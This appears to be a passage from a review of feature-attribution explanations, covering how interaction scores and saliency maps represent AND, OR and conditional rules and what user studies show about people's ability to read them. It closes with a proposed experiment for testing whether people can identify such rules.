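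Lowering the threshold for a negligible effect from 10% to 1% of the standard deviation cut agreement with the true rule's labels from 95% to between 60% and 70%.

### When the list gets long

Simple rules can have very long lists of scores. Written as a sum of products, the rule "any of these ten features" has 1,023 terms, one for every non-empty combination. Butler and colleagues also show how to convert their results into OR terms, which reduces this rule to a single term. However, an AND of ten features, which was a single product, then needs 1,023 terms. A short explanation therefore depends on choosing a representation that suits the rule, but the user is still trying to find out what the rule is.

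Interaction scores still depend on a baseline. If the reference scene already contains a glove, the hitter-glove pair scores 0 under AND and the hitter still gets all the credit. Interaction scores also still can't distinguish the conditional rule from AND when the photograph has no bat, because the rule's only remaining term is the hitter-glove pair.

People also have to read the result. A saliency map can show hundreds of single scores at a glance, but 20 features make 190 pairs, and ProxySPEX needed about 200 terms to match the full accuracy of its trees. Kang et al., Butler et al. and Fumagalli et al. all say that long lists of interactions need better presentation. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* found that pair scores summarized the ANDOR rules somewhat better than single scores, but it tested this with a computer classifier rather than people. For image models, *H-Sets* (2026) limits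 both its own explanations and Archipelago's to five groups each, which keeps them short but omits any further groups. Oh's six labels are probably the easiest of these outputs to read, but Oh didn't test them on users.

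## Whether people can tell which reasoning a model uses

Even a faithful attribution helps only if the reader draws the right conclusion from it. Researchers have tested this by asking participants to name the features a model relied on, to predict its output on a new input, or to decide whether it is fit to use.

Someone can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another. Suppose a person learns from saliency maps that a classifier relies on the hitter and the glove, but not whether it needs both. They can name the features. If they predict the output for photographs that show all four combinations equally often, they will know the answer when both objects or neither is present and have to guess when only one is, so they will be right about 75% of the time. If the hitter and the glove always appear together in the test photographs, they will score 100% without knowing the rule. A person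 can also reject a faulty model because its labels are wrong, without looking at a map.

### Naming the features

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, so that a network could use either the picture or the caption. They trained four networks, varying how often a random word replaced the correct caption. They then tested each network on photographs without captions and concluded that it was using the picture if its accuracy stayed high.

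Fifty people recruited online then looked at maps for one of two networks, one trained on captions that were always correct and the other on captions that were always random. Each person saw four photographs at a time, with maps from either Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They correctly judged which mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were also about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

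The result for the network with correct captions is somewhat doubtful, because when the caption always matches the picture, a network can learn an OR rule in which either is enough. Its accuracy would stay high without captions even though it had been using both. So the people who rated the caption as more important for cabs may have been less wrong than the scoring implies. The network with random captions doesn't have this problem, because its captions were useless. For cabs, people still saw no difference in importance between its captions and pictures. The experiment can't show whether the maps were bad or people misread good ones.

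Saliency maps do influence which features people name. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked people with a technical background what a network was sensitive to when detecting cats and horses. Among people who saw LRP maps, 84% of the features they named were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs. The figure was 55% among people who saw no maps, and the rest of the features they named were general properties such as the background or image quality. The researchers did not check whether the network used the features people named, so the result doesn't show whether people were right to follow the maps.

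*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) compared participants' answers with known correct ones. The researchers generated pictures of two imaginary animals built from blocks, which differ mainly in the position of their legs. The network they trained used leg position, colour and, to a lesser extent, block shape. It made little systematic use of the background or the animal's posture. Participants rated each of these five attributes as relevant or irrelevant.

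The study didn't test saliency maps. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a map can't separate them. It compared three other explanations:

| Explanation | People analysed | Correct answers | Correct about colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures sorted by the network's output | 71 | 80.8% | 59.2% |
| Altered pictures showing what would change the output | 62 | 84.5% | 82.3% |
| Automatically discovered concepts, shown as highlighted regions | 59 | 32.2% | 32.2% |

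The sorted pictures were meant as a simple baseline, but neither of the more elaborate methods clearly beat them overall. The altered pictures helped people notice colour but misled some of them about the background, which changed very slightly along with everything else. People shown the highlighted regions did worse than if they had guessed. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, but they saw the whole animal highlighted.

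In this study, colour distinguished the two animals only when the position of the legs was ambiguous, which is close to a conditional rule. But a network can get the same benefit by adding a small contribution from colour to a large one from the legs, since the small contribution then decides only the close cases. Sixt and colleagues' measurements suggest that the network did roughly this. When they changed an animal's colour, a straight line accounted for 75% of the variation in how the output changed.

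The participants' comments are more informative about combinations. One person dismissed colour because both animals came in blue, and they thought a relevant colour would belong to only one of them. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. The same reasoning would lead someone to dismiss the glove under an AND rule, since gloves would appear in negative photographs as well as positive ones.

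### Predicting the output

Alqaraawi and colleagues also asked their 64 participants to predict whether the network would recognise the cat or horse in 14 new photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar examples and the network's results for them. Half the participants saw a saliency map next to each example, but nobody saw one for the new photograph.

People with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them. This difference is less than one photograph in 14 and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). People had the most trouble when the network was wrong. Across all groups, they were right on 79% of the photographs in which the network correctly found the animal, 47% of those in which it reported an animal that wasn't there, and 37% of those in which it missed one. They generally expected the network to be right, but it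 was right on only 43% of the photographs the researchers had chosen.

The maps for missed animals usually highlighted very little, so they didn't help explain what was lacking. The same problem arose in SMERF with missing boxes. Alqaraawi and colleagues also point out that a map doesn't show how far the output would fall without a feature or whether features interact, and that people find this hard to work out themselves.

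*CoAX* (2026) reports interviews with 20 undergraduates who predicted a model's labels from five attributes. After seeing attributions, they judged new cases by estimating how much each attribute counted for one label or the other and mentally adding up the estimates. This method works for an additive model but not for AND or OR. Someone who has seen the glove score 1/2 next to a hitter will predict 1/2 for a photograph with only a glove, but the right answer is 0 under AND and 1 under OR.

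An additive summary can still help people change a model's output, even if they know nothing about how its features interact. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked people to edit hotel reviews to lower the confidence of classifiers that detect fake reviews. Popular explanations of single predictions didn't help people do this to a classifier based on BERT, but a list of overall word weights from a linear model trained to imitate BERT did.

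### Whether more correct attributions help

Most benchmarks in earlier sections are based on the assumption that more correct attributions are better for users. Earlier tests of this assumption mostly compared existing methods, whose maps also differ in complexity and appearance. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied only correctness.

Their participants saw a jagged curve of 200 points and predicted whether an AI would label it A or B. One stretch of 30 points had an added peak (class A) or valley (class B), but the rest of the curve had natural bumps of similar size, so that stretch was hard to spot. A heatmap showed people where to look but not whether the feature was a peak or a valley, so they still had to look at the curve and work out the rule.

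There was no real AI. The researchers fixed the labels and drew the heatmaps themselves, adding noise to make them look like real attributions. This let them set the overlap between the highlighted stretch and the true one at exactly 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% by sliding the highlight sideways. They assigned 200 people at random to the four levels. Each person made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without, and only the last 20 counted:

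| Overlap | People | Average accuracy | Effect size compared with 100% | Named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | – | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 0.31 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 0.76 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 0.87 | 2 |

The effect size is the drop in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large. The drops at 70% and 55% overlap are clear. The result at 85% is inconclusive because the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 15 percentage points to a gain of about 2. Accuracy barely fell further between 70% and 55%, probably because it was already close to the 50% expected from guessing.

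The average for fully correct heatmaps combines very different scores, since 23 of the 51 people got at least 80% right while many of the others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. Incorrect heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the task.

Only 12 of the 23 people who predicted accurately could state the AI's rule, which was to distinguish peaks from valleys. Another 9 described some other pattern, and 2 described none. Some may have understood the rule but struggled to put it into words, since bumps in an abstract curve are awkward to describe. Conversely, at 85% overlap, 17 people named the rule, but only 8 of them reached 80% accuracy.

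This means that a better benchmark score may make no difference to users if both methods are poor. Raising the overlap from 55% to 70% made almost no difference here. A perfect score doesn't guarantee understanding either, as more than half of the people with perfect heatmaps fell short of 80%. However, the table can't be used to convert other benchmark scores into user understanding. SMERF's 50% threshold, for instance, measures something different from the overlap here. Real maps also go wrong in ways other than shifting sideways, such as scattering attribution over the whole picture.

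Nobody in the study worked without a heatmap, so the near-chance results at 70% and 55% could mean that the heatmaps were useless, or that they distracted people from a feature they might otherwise have found.

Asking users whether they understand is a poor substitute for testing them. In the 55% group, which did barely better than guessing, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with correct heatmaps. Ratings correlated with accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and then weakly to moderately.

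### Rejecting a faulty model

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) studied faulty models, including the dog and bird classifier whose training backgrounds always matched the animal. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs, the model's predicted breeds, and attribution maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

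The median ratings for a sound model were 4, 4 and 3 for the three methods. For a model that relied on the background, they were 2, 2 and 3, so people had doubts but didn't firmly reject it. Most noticed that the maps highlighted something unexpected. People rated a model trained with some wrong labels much more harshly (1, 2 and 1), but they based those ratings almost entirely on its visibly wrong predictions. Adebayo and colleagues caution that this may be because people know what dog breeds look like, and that they might rely more on the maps in an unfamiliar field.

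These participants saw pictures in which the fault was visible on the map. A real tester may not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore told only some of their 200 participants that the model might rely on a spurious signal. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. They saw SmoothGrad maps, a ranking of influential training examples, no explanation, or the results of TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a model is to a concept the user names. These are the median recommendations on the same five-point scale:

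| Explanation | Not warned, sound model | Not warned, faulty model | Warned, sound model | Warned, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. But people who saw the maps were less enthusiastic about it than people who saw no explanation.

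A tester who relied on maps could also reject a sound model. In the computational part of the study, the researchers added a hospital tag to X-rays and ran the images through networks that didn't use the tag. The maps still partly resembled an ideal map for a network that relied only on the tag. The conspicuous watermarks on pictures of cats and dogs caused the same kind of false alarm.

Whether people would recommend a model is an imprecise measure of what they have understood, because their answer depends both on the faults they noticed and on how much they mind them. In pilot tests, Sixt and colleagues found that people would call a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. A rating of 3 might therefore come from someone who missed the fault or from someone who noticed it and didn't mind.

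### The pattern across 68 studies

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of how saliency maps affect people's performance on image tasks. Forty-seven of them compared maps with no explanation. Of these, 55% found a benefit in at least one condition, 70% found no effect in at least one, and 30% found that maps made performance worse. The figures overlap because one study can report all three results. They also give a small pilot the same weight as a large experiment, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis, so the figures don't show how large the typical effect is.

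The conditions matter more than the totals, and benefits were most consistent when people had to detect a bias. Müller counts both Adebayo studies among these benefits because people with maps recommended the biased model less. The researchers who ran the studies stress that most people didn't reject it. They and Müller interpret the same data differently because they disagree about how much help is enough.

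Attribution maps rarely helped people classify images themselves. They helped only if the AI was right, and could lead people to copy its mistakes if it was wrong. When people were asked to judge the AI instead, the maps tended to help more if it was wrong.

Three 2022 experiments by Colin and others, described in the review, show that whether maps help people predict a model's output depends on the task. Maps helped when the model had a bias and when it distinguished two similar kinds of leaf. They didn't help when it confused two similar species of fox, presumably because the highlighted regions looked much the same for both. Müller concludes that maps are useful when people need to know which parts of an image a model uses. But to tell AND from OR, people need to know how the model combines what is in those parts.

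### Rules that combine features

None of the experiments above gave people attributions for a model known to follow an AND, XOR or conditional rule and asked them to identify the rule. Müller's review doesn't group its studies by how the model combined features, and it excludes studies that measured only understanding.

A few studies partly address this question. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), people read a decision tree or a list of if-then rules about diabetes risk and had to say for which group of patients smoking was relevant. This tested whether they could identify a gate, but they were shown the rules themselves, not attributions. *FINCH* (2025) presents a tool that displays interactions. Its users, all experienced in machine learning, found that display the hardest part to understand. Users of *XALIGN* (2026), another visual tool, could see which features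 were important but had more trouble seeing why the model made a particular prediction, partly because features interacted. The evidence from both tools consists of comments from people trying them out, so it shows that some users have difficulty but not how often people get the rule wrong.

AND and OR give the same Shapley values when a photograph contains both objects and the baseline is an empty scene, so people who see only such photographs and scores can't tell the two rules apart, however skilled they are. Other scores or a wider range of photographs can contain the information needed to distinguish the rules, but people may not extract it. Some SMERF maps look alike under different rules, which suggests that people would struggle, though no participants judged the maps.

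Only 14 of 51 people could name a one-feature rule from perfect heatmaps, but people might do better with a rule that combines two clear objects. The single feature was a peak in a noisy curve, which is hard to see and describe. An object such as a glove is easy to see and describe, and everyone has met AND rules in daily life.

### An experiment that would test it

Researchers could train networks to follow AND or OR on two invented objects and check each network on every combination of the objects, as SMERF does. Invented objects keep people from relying on what they already know. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) used imaginary patients from outer space for this purpose. It separated predicting a diagnosis from saying whether a risk score would go up or down after one measurement changed, and both tasks would be useful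 here.

The most important comparison group would see pictures and outputs but no attributions. Outputs for all four combinations are enough to identify the rule, so without this group a correct answer wouldn't show that the scores had helped. Half of the people in each group would see only pictures with both objects, and half would see all four combinations. The table shows how often a perfect reader, who knew how the scores were calculated, could tell AND from OR:

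| What people see with each picture | Only pictures with both objects | All four combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 50% | 100% |
| Output and Shapley values, empty-scene baseline | 50% | 100% |
| Output and Shapley values, uniform background | 100% | 100% |
| Output and the score for the pair | 100% | 100% |

The shortfall from these figures would measure how well people read the scores. To separate reading mistakes from errors in the scores themselves, some participants should get exact values calculated from the rule, and others the values that a standard method computes for the trained network. Another group could read the rule in plain words, to check that people understand the questions.

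Participants would name the objects the model uses, predict its output, and choose its rule from a list of descriptions. Predictions for pictures with a single object need a separate score because AND and OR differ only on those pictures. Instead of making a vague recommendation, participants could decide whether the model meets a stated requirement, such as giving a positive output only when both objects are present, since that question has a right answer.

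A good second round would test people on a conditional rule. Those who trust the gate's Shapley value of 0 can be expected to call the gate irrelevant, which would be a mistake. Another group, shown Oh's "inactive" label, would probably make the same mistake, while a group shown pair scores might avoid it.

The groups would have to be fairly large. Baer and colleagues planned for 50 people in each, expecting to detect a difference of 8.6 percentage points four times out of five. But accuracy in their group with correct heatmaps varied more than they had assumed, with a standard deviation of 0.237 instead of 0.173. If every group varied that much, detecting the same difference would take about 94 people in each.
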